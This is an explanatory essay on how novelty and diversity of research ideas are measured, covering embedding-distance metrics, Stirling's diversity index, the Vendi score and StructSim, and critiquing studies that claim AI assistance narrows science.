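# How to measure the novelty and diversity of research ideas, and how far the measures can be trusted

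## What novelty, diversity and narrowing mean, and when a metric is valid

A novelty metric scores how new a research idea is, and a diversity metric scores how varied a set of ideas is. Some metrics compare a paper's wording with that of earlier papers. Others use the combinations of sources a paper cites, the number of times the same proposal appears in a set, or the average of experts' ratings. Zhao and Zhang (2025) write in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* that such scores could help journal editors, peer reviewers and funding agencies.

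Scientists now use language models to propose hypotheses and experiments, which gives the metrics another use. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for this into five families: supplying the model with related literature, steering it through the prompt, having it search through and refine many candidates, setting several models to debate, and retraining the model. It also cites evidence that better retrieval of literature often makes a model's output less varied, because the model relies too heavily on the passages it receives. If many scientists consult the same few models, the range of ideas that a field pursues could shrink even while each scientist is pleased with what the model offers.

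Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI agents now do some of this research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes copies of one model that propose, run and revise alignment experiments on their own. The copies "quickly settled on similar ideas" when they weren't given different starting points. That result comes from one experiment on one problem. Whether AI assistance is narrowing alignment research as a whole is a much larger question, and a metric used to answer it can easily measure something else.

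### Novelty and diversity

An idea is a research question and a proposed way to answer it. Two teams that both ask whether a model conceals what it knows have different ideas if one reads the model's activations and the other questions it in conversation.

Novelty is how far an idea differs from the work that existed before it, so it depends on which earlier work the comparison includes. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, state as a principle that a paper has no intrinsic novelty, only novelty relative to some body of prior work. Zhao and Zhang add that nobody has a knowledge base spanning every discipline and period, so almost every measure captures local novelty. For example, a forty-year-old technique from statistics can be new to every alignment researcher.

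Novelty is also separate from merit and influence. Shahhosseini and colleagues treat creativity as novelty plus value, where value means that an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. A proposal can be novel and make no sense. Zhao and Zhang conclude that a measure of novelty should compare a paper with what came before it and ignore its later impact. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity was novel even though it took 34 years to be recognized.

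Diversity is how varied a set of ideas is, so a single idea has none. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, complains that people in policy debates often treat diversity as a quality of a favoured option, although it belongs to the whole system. Suppose five researchers ask the same model for a project, and all five propose the same thing, which nobody has ever published. The set has no diversity, although every proposal is as novel as possible. Averaging the five novelty scores would hide the repetition unless the metric also compared the proposals with one another.

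*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment with a similar result. Participants with a university education worked on tasks such as devising new features for a company's products. Those who used ChatGPT became individually more creative, but their ideas were more alike than those of people working without it. Thirty days later, the gain in creativity had vanished but the extra similarity remained. The tasks were short exercises, very different from choosing a research programme, but they show that individual creativity and group diversity can move in opposite directions.

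### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling divides diversity into three properties, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Variety is the number of categories in use. Ten proposals spread over five method families (categories of approach, such as self-training or data filtering) have more variety than ten proposals from two families. Balance, which ecologists call evenness, is how evenly the proposals are spread across the categories. Two proposals in each of five families are more balanced than six in one family and one in each of the others. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Five ways of filtering training data are less disparate than five approaches with little in common. In Stirling's example, a community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

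He combines the three in one formula:

D = Σ d_ij · p_i · p_j

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of the set that fall into categories i and j, d_ij is the distance between those categories, and the sum counts each pair of different categories once. If all the distances are 1 and the ten proposals are split evenly across five families, there are ten pairs of families, each contributing 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so D is 0.40. With six proposals in one family and one in each of the other four, D is 4 × 0.06 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.30.

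But the evenly spread set also drops to 0.30 if the distance between its families shrinks to 0.75. D can therefore fall because researchers crowd into a favourite approach or because approaches become variants of each other, and its value alone does not show which happened. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way. His more general version puts one adjustable exponent on the distances and another on the shares, so a user can see how much the result depends on the weight given to each.

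Mean pairwise distance, a much more common statistic, has the same difficulty. If each text counts as its own category, D equals the mean distance between pairs of texts multiplied by a constant that depends only on the number of texts. So a fall in mean pairwise distance, which many studies report as a loss of diversity, doesn't show what kind of loss occurred. Counting categories has a separate problem, because the analyst has to decide where to draw the boundaries and will find more variety with finer categories.

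### Narrowing

Narrowing means that diversity is lower than it would have been without AI assistance. If alignment researchers covered 40 distinct questions last year and 50 this year, but would have covered 70 this year without AI, then the field has narrowed even though its diversity rose. Diversity can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a large funder changing its priorities or an experiment showing that a popular approach fails. Without a comparison group, we therefore can't tell from a trend in diversity whether AI has narrowed the field. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about claims that language models all give similar answers. It argues that homogeneity is comparative, so a similarity score can't measure it without a reference point.

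Narrowing isn't necessarily bad, either. Stirling points out that diversity usually involves trade-offs, and that deliberate diversification means backing options that look weaker. Its main benefit in research is flexibility when nobody can foresee which line of work will succeed. Alignment research seems to be in that position now, though this is a judgment about the field that can't be derived from any diversity metric.

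### One model, one team, one field

Ecologists distinguish species diversity within a site, differences between sites, and diversity across the whole region. Schaeffer and colleagues apply this scheme to language models, measuring variation within one model's answers, between models, and in the pool of all answers. For research ideas, the useful levels are one model's outputs, one team or run of agents, and a whole field.

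Results at these levels can disagree. If every model gives varied answers but all models give the same range of answers, a field gains little from having many of them. Conversely, ten teams that each pursue a single, different approach can make up a very diverse field. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) measured the diversity of each participant's own ideas separately from that of ideas drawn from across a group. People who received a list of strategies from a model each produced a less varied set of ideas than people who received no help. While the model's help was available, however, ideas pooled across participants were about equally varied in every condition, even among people who had all seen the same model-written ideas. The experimenters had expected those people's ideas to converge.

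A metric may also work at one level and fail at another. Counting near-identical proposals makes sense within a run of agents that all tackle one problem. Across a field, most papers differ because they concern different problems, so the count could stay near zero even if everyone adopted the same method. Citation-based metrics can work across a field, but they need reference lists, so they cannot score a batch of raw proposals from one model.

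### Embeddings and citation networks

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, by which a model represents a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and cosine distance is one minus that cosine. In two dimensions, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and their distance is 0.2. Longer lists add more terms to the sum. The method takes little compute and needs no categories, but the distance has no natural unit, so nobody can tell from a distance of 0.2 alone whether two proposals contain the same idea.

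In a citation network, each paper is a point and each reference is an arrow from the citing paper to the one it cites. A paper's outgoing arrows exist on the day it appears. Metrics of unusual combinations use these arrows, on the theory that a paper citing two journals rarely cited together has joined distant pieces of knowledge. The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work instead of, or together with, the sources it built on, so it can be calculated only after incoming arrows have built up, which takes years.

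### What a metric has to pass

Novelty and diversity are what social scientists call constructs, which can't be observed directly. Researchers have to infer them from something observable, and doing so requires assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out how to test such assumptions, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models that grade other models' work. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. There are several kinds of test for it, and a metric can do well on one and badly on another.

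Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a changing score may also reflect a real change in what is being measured, as when adults get shorter with age.

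Convergent validity is agreement with an independent measure of the same property. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), papers that experts had tagged as novel scored higher on a new text-based measure, for every type of novelty tag. An older measure based on unusual pairs of cited journals did less well, but the same people built the new measure and ran the test. Zhao and Zhang describe a 2019 study in which the older measure did agree with expert assessments, so the result seems to depend on the experts and the papers. The measures being compared also need to be independent. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores for the risk of reoffending will agree if both rely on arrest records, even if those records are flawed, and two diversity metrics built on embeddings could agree for a similar reason.

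Disagreement between metrics can be informative. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors in the persona of a poet known for startling imagery, the number of dimensions spanned by the embeddings of the pooled answers rose from about 44 to 120. The effective number of distinct ideas, based on a language model's label for each answer, went from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change. These labels are also less reliable for the poetic answers, because the labelling model failed to classify many more of them than of the original answers. Still, the embeddings alone would have suggested a large gain in diversity.

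A metric also has to distinguish its target from related properties, above all quality, topic and writing style. Liu and Zhai took conference papers whose reviewers strongly agreed about their novelty, half of them rated very high and half very low. The scores of one automatic system correlated with the reviewers' at 0.69. But the conference had accepted nearly all the high-novelty papers and rejected nearly all the low-novelty ones. Among accepted papers alone the correlation disappeared, so the system's scores had apparently reflected the papers' quality.

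Shared topic is at least as serious a problem for similarity scores. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, answers to unrelated prompts typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that express different ideas reach 0.70 to 0.72. A high similarity may therefore reflect little more than a shared topic. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so they could not determine how much a shared writing style adds to similarity within a topic.

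A valid novelty score should presumably predict something about a paper's future, and researchers usually test this with citations. Zhao and Zhang note two problems with this test: citations may rise and then fall as novelty increases, and authors cite for many reasons. If a score fails to predict citations, it is therefore hard to tell whether the score is a poor measure of novelty or citations are a poor test of it.

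### Ranking papers and tracking a trend

The last requirement is comparability over time, and most validation studies do not touch it. They ask whether a metric puts papers in the right order. Suppose the score of paper i in year t has three parts:

score_it = novelty_it + drift_t + error_it

Drift is anything that raises or lowers all of one year's scores by the same amount. It does not change how papers rank within that year, so the metric can still agree closely with experts. Between years, however, the change in the average score is the change in novelty plus the change in drift, and collecting more papers reduces only the random error. A metric too noisy to judge any single paper can still give a good average over thousands if the drift is small. Liu and Zhai therefore test their systems by pass rates over many papers and do not guarantee results for individual ones.

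Some drift in scores comes from changes in the bibliographic record, such as databases adding older papers or reference lists growing longer. A growing literature can also lower novelty scores even when the metric works correctly. Liu and Zhai require a novelty score to fall as the comparison pool covers more of a paper's content, and a larger literature tends to cover more. Average novelty could therefore decline in a field even if its researchers are spread across as many questions as ever.

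For alignment research, the worst case is drift that begins when researchers start using AI assistance. If they polish their abstracts with the same models, their phrasing may become more similar, and the embeddings may move closer together while the ideas stay as different as before. Re-scoring every year's papers with one fixed embedding model and samples of equal size would remove drift caused by changes in the measurement method, but not the effect of shared phrasing. To deal with that, an analyst has to rewrite all the texts in one neutral style before scoring them, or have people compare the ideas directly.

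## Measuring distance between texts with embeddings

For every embedding metric, the analyst picks a text to represent each idea, runs it through an embedding model, computes distances between the embeddings, and reduces those distances to one number. A computer does the last three steps in minutes, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But each step involves a choice, and different choices can make the same set of ideas look narrow or diverse.

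### Choosing the text

The text can be a title, an abstract, both together, or a short statement of the idea that a language model has extracted from the paper. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, tested how much this choice matters. For 500 submissions to a machine-learning conference, they checked how many relevant earlier papers each method could find in a collection of 259,340 AI papers. Using titles alone, SPECTER2, an embedding model trained on scientific papers, found an average of 16% of the relevant papers in its first 30 results. Using abstracts raised this to 26%, and using both raised it to 28%. A keyword search without embeddings also reached 28%. A novelty score based on the closest earlier paper is too high whenever the search misses that paper.

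An abstract also contains background and results, and a single embedding blends all of it. Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model write out each paper's research question, method and findings separately, and trained a separate embedding model for each of the three. This makes it possible to detect when two papers address similar questions with different methods. That would be useful for alignment research, where AI assistance might shrink the range of methods without shrinking the range of questions. However, the results depend on the language model that does the extraction, which can drop or distort the unusual part of an idea.

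The analyst has to use the same kind of text for every idea. If some ideas are written as two-sentence proposals and others as 200-word abstracts, some of the distance between them will come from differences in length and purpose.

### Scoring one idea's novelty

The simplest novelty score is the distance from an idea to the closest earlier paper:

N(v) = 1 − max cos(v, p)

Here v is the idea's embedding, and the maximum is over the embeddings p of all earlier papers in the collection. One very similar earlier paper is enough to lower the score, which matches what people usually mean when they say an idea has already been done.

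Averaging the distance to several neighbours is less sensitive to one bad match, but it measures how crowded the area is and can miss an exact precedent. Suppose one idea duplicates an obscure paper, at distance 0, and lies 0.30 from its next four neighbours, while another lies 0.20 from each of its five nearest papers. Their average distances are 0.24 and 0.20, so the duplicate gets the higher novelty score.

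Shahhosseini and colleagues describe two scores from 2024 that average in this way. Historical Dissimilarity (HD) is the mean Euclidean distance from an idea to its five most similar earlier abstracts. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of two arrows. For arrows of length 1 it equals the square root of twice the cosine distance, so both distances pick the same neighbours. Overall Novelty (ON) adds information about current work:

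ON = HD × CI / CD

CI is the average citation count of the five contemporary papers most similar to the idea, and CD is how dissimilar those papers are from it. ON is a strange score to use for narrowing, because an idea scores higher when it is far from old work, close to current work, and surrounded by highly cited papers. If a whole field crowded onto one fashionable topic, its average ON could easily rise.

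Both scores also depend on how densely a field publishes. Shahhosseini and colleagues note that an idea in language processing, where papers are packed closely together, will look less novel than one in quantum biology. Relative neighbour density (RND) tries to correct for this. First compute ND(v), the average cosine distance from an idea to its nearest papers, and then do the same for each of those papers. The comparison is a ratio:

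RND(v) = ND(v) / average ND of v's neighbours

If an idea lies 0.36 from its neighbours on average, and they lie 0.12 from theirs, RND is 3, and the idea is unusually isolated for its area. Shahhosseini and colleagues invert this ratio in their survey. Since they also define ND as a distance, their version would give the more crowded idea the higher score, so anyone taking the formula from there should check it first. They report that RND separated novel from ordinary papers with an AUROC above 0.80 in both computer science and biomedicine. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

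### Scoring the spread of a set

For diversity there is no need for earlier papers, only for the distances within the set. Mean pairwise distance averages over all pairs of the n ideas:

MPD = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(v_i, v_j)), summed over pairs i < j

Other metrics use the distance 1 − cos(v_i, c) between each embedding v_i and the centroid c, which is the average of all the embeddings. Some take the mean of these distances, and others take the largest, which acts as a kind of radius for the set.

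The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed, aims to give an effective number of distinct items. Fill a table with the similarity of every idea to every other idea, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide the whole table by n. The function that supplies the similarities is called the kernel, and cosine similarity is a common choice. Then compute the table's eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n, which add up to 1 and describe how much of the set lies along each of its independent directions. The score is

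Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly they are spread. If all the ideas are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If the embeddings of all n ideas are at right angles to one another, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

The choice of summary statistic matters because very different sets of ideas can have the same mean pairwise distance. Suppose Set A has ten ideas, with every pair 0.40 apart, and Set B has two groups of five identical ideas, with the groups 0.72 apart. Of the 45 pairs in Set B, 20 are at distance 0 and 25 are at 0.72, so the mean is 25 × 0.72 / 45 = 0.40, the same as in Set A.

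| Metric | Set A: ten separate ideas | Set B: two ideas, five copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean distance to the centroid | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Largest distance from the centroid | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (cosine kernel) | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The first two rows had to agree because, for embeddings of length 1, the mean distance to the centroid equals 1 − √(1 − MPD × (n − 1)/n), where MPD is the mean pairwise distance and n is the number of texts. In sets of equal size, the two measures carry the same information, so a study that reports both has only one result.

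The Vendi score differs between the two sets because it uses the whole table of similarities. In both sets the largest eigenvalue is 0.64, which reflects what all ten ideas share. The remaining 0.36 is split into nine eigenvalues of 0.04 in Set A but is a single eigenvalue in Set B. Mean pairwise distance could therefore stay the same even if AI assistance led ten researchers to produce two clusters of similar ideas instead of ten moderately different ones.

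Set A's Vendi score of 4.2 depends on the kernel and isn't a count of its ten ideas. Squaring every similarity before computing the score also gives a valid kernel, but it raises Set A's score to 7.0, while Set B's barely changes, at 2.0. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same kernel.

### Agreement with expert scores

Liu and colleagues tested whether these distances match experts' judgments of novelty, using 93 research ideas that experts had scored for novelty from 1 to 10. For each idea, they found the most similar paper in their collection and took one minus the similarity as the novelty score, the simplest of the formulas above. SPECTER2's scores had a correlation of 0.333 with the experts' average scores. The correlation was 0.287 for E5, a general-purpose embedding model, and 0.157 for SciNCL, which, like SPECTER2, was trained on citation links.

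A correlation of 0.333 means the distances account for about 11% of the variation in the expert scores. With only 93 ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.50. The relationship is probably real, but the test provides little evidence about whether SPECTER2 is better than E5, and SciNCL's result is compatible with no relationship.

Liu and colleagues' own method did slightly better, at 0.370. A language model breaks the idea into linked claims, and the method finds each claim's closest precedent among earlier questions, methods or findings. The score is

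N = 1 − Σ s·w / Σ w

where s is a claim's similarity to that precedent and w is a weight that is larger for claims connected to many others. GPT-5.2, asked to rate the ideas directly, reached 0.425.

They argue that a correlation of 0.37 is close to the best anyone could expect, because the experts disagreed so much among themselves. Their agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and two experts rating the same idea differed by 1.8 points on average. But this much disagreement implies a higher ceiling than they suggest. If a single expert's score has a reliability of 0.25, a perfect measure of whatever the experts agree on would correlate with that score at √0.25, or 0.5. Averaging several experts removes some of the noise, and with three per idea the ceiling would be about 0.7, well above what embedding distances achieve.

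One idea in the test shows how a method of this kind can go wrong. The proposal applied "probabilistic opinion pooling", a way of combining several sources' probabilities, to question answering. The technique is old, and the experts gave the idea a middling 5.67. Liu and colleagues' method gave it 9.79, because the best precedent it found for the technique was a 2015 paper on combining belief functions. They attribute the error to terminology, since the classical literature uses the term "linear opinion pooling". Their collection may also have contributed, because it covers only four AI categories and so omits much of the work in statistics and decision theory where the technique developed.

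### Comparing the structure of ideas

Two ideas can work differently despite similar wording, or work the same way despite having few words in common. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how ideas work. Their method, also called StructSim, uses a language model to split each idea into a core part and supporting parts, and to describe each part at three levels: its purpose, the mechanism that achieves it, and the concrete implementation. In one of their examples, two ways of washing clothes with less water both use microbubbles. They share an implementation but have different mechanisms, because one floats the dirt away on the bubbles and the other vibrates the bubbles to knock the dirt loose.

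StructSim then embeds these short descriptions, groups similar ones into concepts, and matches the parts of one idea with the closest parts of the other. The final similarity is a weighted sum:

S = 0.2 × purpose + 0.4 × mechanism + 0.3 × implementation + 0.1 × links between levels

Core parts get 1.25 times the weight of the others. Yang and colleagues chose these weights by judgment and do not claim they are the best. To score a whole set of ideas, the method takes the highest coverage any single idea gives each concept, then adds up these values. If three ideas cover a concept at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the concept contributes 0.8, so repeating an approach adds nothing.

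Twelve people with engineering experience, three per problem, judged ideas for four product-design problems, such as a measuring cup for blind people. In one experiment, they saw a source idea and two variants and picked the variant more like the source. StructSim agreed with the majority of judges in 87.1% of 233 cases. The best embedding baseline agreed in 56.2%, and an ordinary embedding of the whole text agreed in 52.4%. Guessing would give 50%.

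Much of this 31-percentage-point gap comes from two kinds of comparison, in which both variants kept the source's core mechanism and one changed either a supporting part or the implementation. Whole-text embeddings were right in only 5% and 3% of these cases. A measure that missed the difference would score near 50%, so something in the texts must have consistently pulled the embeddings towards the wrong variant. A language model wrote all the variants, and its way of rewording them may be the cause. Without those two kinds of comparison, StructSim agreed in 128 of 140 cases (91%) and whole-text embeddings in 109 (78%). When the variants differed only in whether they kept the core mechanism, embeddings agreed in 94% of cases and StructSim in 92%.

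In the other experiment, each method picked ten ideas from a pool of 60 to add as much diversity as possible to 40 existing ideas. The engineers rated the novelty of StructSim's picks relative to the existing ideas at 3.37 out of 5, and that of the embedding picks at 2.12. This result is the more worrying one for measuring diversity with embeddings, because the engineers mostly found the ideas farthest away in embedding space not very different. Yang and colleagues didn't include a random selection, so we don't know whether the embeddings were better than chance.

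StructSim had an advantage in the first experiment because the variants differed in exactly the components it was built to separate. Product ideas are also simpler than research ideas. Purpose, mechanism and implementation correspond fairly naturally to research question, method and experimental set-up, but nobody seems to have tested whether a language model can reliably separate them in alignment papers. Even on products, StructSim was weakest (69%) when only the implementation differed, largely because it grouped different implementations under one concept.

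### Style mistaken for content

An embedding reflects how a text is written as well as what it proposes. Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, found the same problem with a different text measure. He trained a small language model on Wikipedia and scored papers by their surprisal, meaning how improbable each successive word was under the model. Across 80 papers from a yearly competition in identifying authors, the 25 that three experts all called novel had higher average surprisal than the rest. But eight papers that the experts did not all call novel also scored high. Two were full of mathematical notation, one addressed the reader informally as "you", three came from a single team with a consistent style, and two were borderline.

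The problem is worse when different writers produce the groups being compared, as with AI-assisted and unassisted papers. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to lack knowledge of one topic, such as dental hygiene or vaccination, to test whether they would produce fresher ideas about it. A much larger model then developed each rough idea into a proposal. The team chose not to compare the rough ideas with the finished proposals by embedding distance, because differences between the models that wrote them typically dominate the result.

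The usual remedy is to rewrite every text in one neutral style, which works only if real differences in content survive the rewriting. There is some evidence that they can. Wang had ChatGPT paraphrase two sentences twenty times each. One was about observing quantum entanglement at low temperature, and the other was about observing it at room temperature, which is far harder. The room-temperature versions still had higher surprisal on average.

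But a rewriting model can change the idea along with the style. In the larger of the two model sizes that D'Ambrosio and colleagues tested, the ignorant models' rough ideas were generally distinct in embedding space from those of ordinary models. After the rewriting model had developed all the ideas, only some of the differences remained statistically significant, although a language-model judge still rated the ignorant models' proposals as more novel on three of the four topics. The loss of stylistic differences may explain part of this change, but part certainly came from changes in content, since the rewriting model added standard knowledge such as nylon bristles and waxed floss. It also kept making unusual ideas more conventional until the team instructed it to follow the original and scored it on doing so.

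Careless rewriting could therefore create the narrowing that the analyst is trying to detect. I would want to check that people can match each rewritten idea to its original, and to rewrite some ideas twice and measure the distance between the two versions. Any difference between groups that is smaller than that distance could easily be noise from the rewriting.

### Topic mistaken for idea

Texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ, as Schaeffer and colleagues' similarity figures showed. SPECTER2 and SciNCL are likely to be especially prone to this because they were trained on citation links, and papers on the same topic tend to cite one another whatever approach they take. A set of ideas that applies one method to ten safety problems will therefore look more diverse than a set that applies ten methods to one problem.

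D'Ambrosio and colleagues deal with this by removing from each embedding the part that points in the topic's direction and rescaling the remainder to length 1. Suppose two embeddings each have a component of 0.8 along the topic direction, and their remaining components, of length 0.6, are at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and their distance is 0.36. After this adjustment, their similarity is 0 and their distance is 1.

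Subtracting the topic also magnifies all the other differences that remain between texts, including differences in style. It assumes that the topic is a single direction that an analyst can identify, which is reasonable for answers to one prompt but much less so for a whole field. D'Ambrosio and colleagues thought that, even after the subtraction, their embedding model might represent fine distinctions within a topic poorly.

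A cruder solution is to compare only ideas that address the same question. Across a field, someone has to sort the papers by question first, and the comparison doesn't measure whether the range of questions is shrinking. Embedding the question and the method separately makes that measurement possible, but it relies on accurate extraction of both from the text.

### Dependence on the embedding model

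Embedding models don't share a common scale for similarity. In Liu and colleagues' data, pairs of papers with related research questions had an average similarity of 0.942 under SPECTER2, and pairs with unrelated questions averaged 0.836. After the model was trained further to distinguish the two kinds of pairs, the averages were 0.792 and 0.058.

A diversity score has no absolute meaning, because the average similarity between unrelated papers depends on the model. For ten papers on unrelated questions, if every pair has that average similarity, the Vendi score is about 2.1 with the original SPECTER2 and 9.9 with the retrained version. A reader who saw only the first number would conclude that the ten papers contained two ideas. For the same reason, a cut-off for near-duplicates chosen with one model is meaningless with another.

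The remedy is to repeat the analysis with several embedding models and check whether they agree on which group scores higher, ignoring the size of the scores. If they disagree, the finding is fragile. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the models would react similarly to a change in phrasing. It helps to include a measure that doesn't use whole-text embeddings, such as experts' judgments on a sample of text pairs.

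Using one model for all years avoids mixing scales, but the model may handle newer terms poorly. SPECTER2 dates from 2023, and some of the vocabulary of current alignment research is newer than that. This could make recent papers look more alike, or more scattered, than they are.

### Sample size and outliers

The largest distance from the centroid (the radius) tends to grow with the number of papers, even when the field has not changed. Suppose 1% of a field's papers lie beyond some distance. A random sample of 50 papers has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has a 99% chance. If AI-assisted papers are the smaller group, as they would be in the early years of adoption, they will tend to have a smaller radius because there are fewer of them.

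A single odd paper can also largely determine the result when the measure is the largest distance from the centroid. If 100 papers are all 0.40 apart, adding one misfiled paper at a distance of 0.90 from each of them raises the largest distance from the centroid from 0.22 to 0.86, but raises the mean pairwise distance only from 0.40 to 0.41.

The Vendi score also rises with sample size. Ten ideas that are all 0.40 apart score 4.2, and a hundred score 12.1. Mean pairwise distance is the safest of these metrics when sample sizes differ, because its expected value in a random sample doesn't depend on the sample's size.

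Repeatedly drawing equal-sized samples from each group and averaging the results removes the advantage the larger group gets from its size, but outliers still dominate every sample they appear in. Replacing the maximum distance with, for example, the 90th percentile removes their influence, but it also discards the most unusual tenth of the papers. In a young field those papers may be the ones that matter, and an analyst who cares about them has to read them to decide which are original and which are misfiled.

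Comparing samples of equal size can also miss a field's growth. If AI assistance doubles the number of papers and the extra ones are on new topics, the field as a whole covers more topics, but comparing 200 papers with 200 others may not show the increase.

### Incoherent text

None of these formulas measure whether an idea makes sense. Suppose the embeddings of papers in one research area are at right angles to those in another, and a proposal combines terms from both areas without any workable connection. If its embedding lies midway between the two, its cosine distance from each area will be 0.29, which could easily exceed the distance of a sound new idea from its neighbours. A brilliant synthesis of the two areas might have the same embedding.

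Surprisal has the same weakness, since nonsense can also score as highly novel. In Wang's example about observing entangled quantum states, the model ranked "low" as the most probable next word before "temperature", and "room" as the sixth. The higher surprisal of "room" correctly marks the more novel claim. But of the 50,304 entries in the model's vocabulary, 50,298 ranked below "room", and all of these would have scored as even more novel, although nearly all would have produced nonsense.

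D'Ambrosio and colleagues compared ideas from ignorant and ordinary models on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The ignorant models' ideas were clearly separate from the ordinary models' in embedding space, but the judge rated them no more novel or useful.

The obvious fix is to screen out incoherent proposals first, using experts or a language model, and measure diversity among the rest. But a strict screen will also remove some of the most original proposals, because unfamiliar ideas are harder to follow. Screening can also distort comparisons between AI-assisted and unassisted groups. If language models make weak proposals read fluently, more of the AI-assisted ones will pass, and the two groups will not have met the same standard. Reporting diversity both before and after screening at least shows how much the result depends on it.

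## What embedding studies have found about AI-assisted science

A prominent claim that AI narrows science rests on the least robust of these statistics, the largest distance from the centroid. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, in a corpus of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Later studies looked at grant proposals, ideas from AI agents, and which proteins biologists choose to study. "AI" means something different in almost every one of these studies, which matters more for alignment research than the size of the effects.

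### Machine learning in the natural sciences

Hao and colleagues took their papers from OpenAlex, an open bibliographic database, and covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used BERT, an older language model, to find the papers that use AI. They trained it to distinguish papers in AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers by their titles and abstracts. It labelled 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI papers. Twelve experts checked 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one, and agreed almost perfectly. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 against the experts' majority verdicts. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that get flagged, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

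Hao and colleagues then embedded the papers with SPECTER2, which represents each one as a list of 768 numbers. For each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the centroid of each sample, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They call this distance the sample's knowledge extent. After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The pattern also held with cosine distance, with fewer dimensions, in a second database, and among the 4.8 million papers published since 2023.

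Their abstract describes this as a 4.63% shrinkage in the "collective volume of scientific topics", but knowledge extent is a radius. In 768 dimensions, reducing a sphere's radius by 4.63% leaves less than a trillionth of its volume. Science clearly hasn't lost nearly all its topics, so the change in volume isn't the share of topics lost, and neither is the 4.63% change in radius.

It also compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed. AI-assisted papers can cover a narrow range of topics and still add some that nobody had studied before, and the comparison doesn't show what their authors would have studied without AI.

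### Other explanations for the contraction

The classifier flags papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those in AI journals, so the AI papers it selects share a vocabulary. That alone could make their embeddings more similar. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1, and that every AI paper has a component of 0.3 along a "machine learning" direction that other papers lack. If the rest of each embedding varies as much as in other papers, all distances among the AI papers are multiplied by √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954, a 4.6% reduction without any change in subject matter. Papers that use electron microscopes might look just as narrow for the same reason. Hao and colleagues used nanotechnology as a comparison when they studied citations, but not when they measured knowledge extent.

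The other papers may also include more outliers. Hao and colleagues repeated their citation analysis without reviews, letters, editorials and errata, which made up about 9% of the papers. They describe no such check for knowledge extent, where one erratum in a sample of 1,000 can determine the result. The very small p-values don't resolve this problem, because the calculation treats 1,000 repeated draws from the same papers as separate observations, and drawing more samples could make the p-values even smaller.

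Scientists who adopt AI may already have been working on different topics from those who don't. Hao and colleagues matched adopters with non-adopters who had similar early careers, but they used the match to compare citations and output, not topics. They attribute the contraction to AI use being concentrated where data are plentiful. Across topics, the share of AI papers correlates with how often titles and abstracts mention data, at 0.24 in the early machine-learning period and 0.43 since 2023. AI papers are likely to mention datasets, which would raise this correlation. If people in data-rich areas find AI more useful, AI papers will cluster there even if nobody changes topic. The contraction persisted when Hao and colleagues compared only topics with similar amounts of data, similar funding or similar past impact. This makes the clustering less likely to fully account for the contraction,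 although topics whose papers mention data equally often can differ greatly in other ways.

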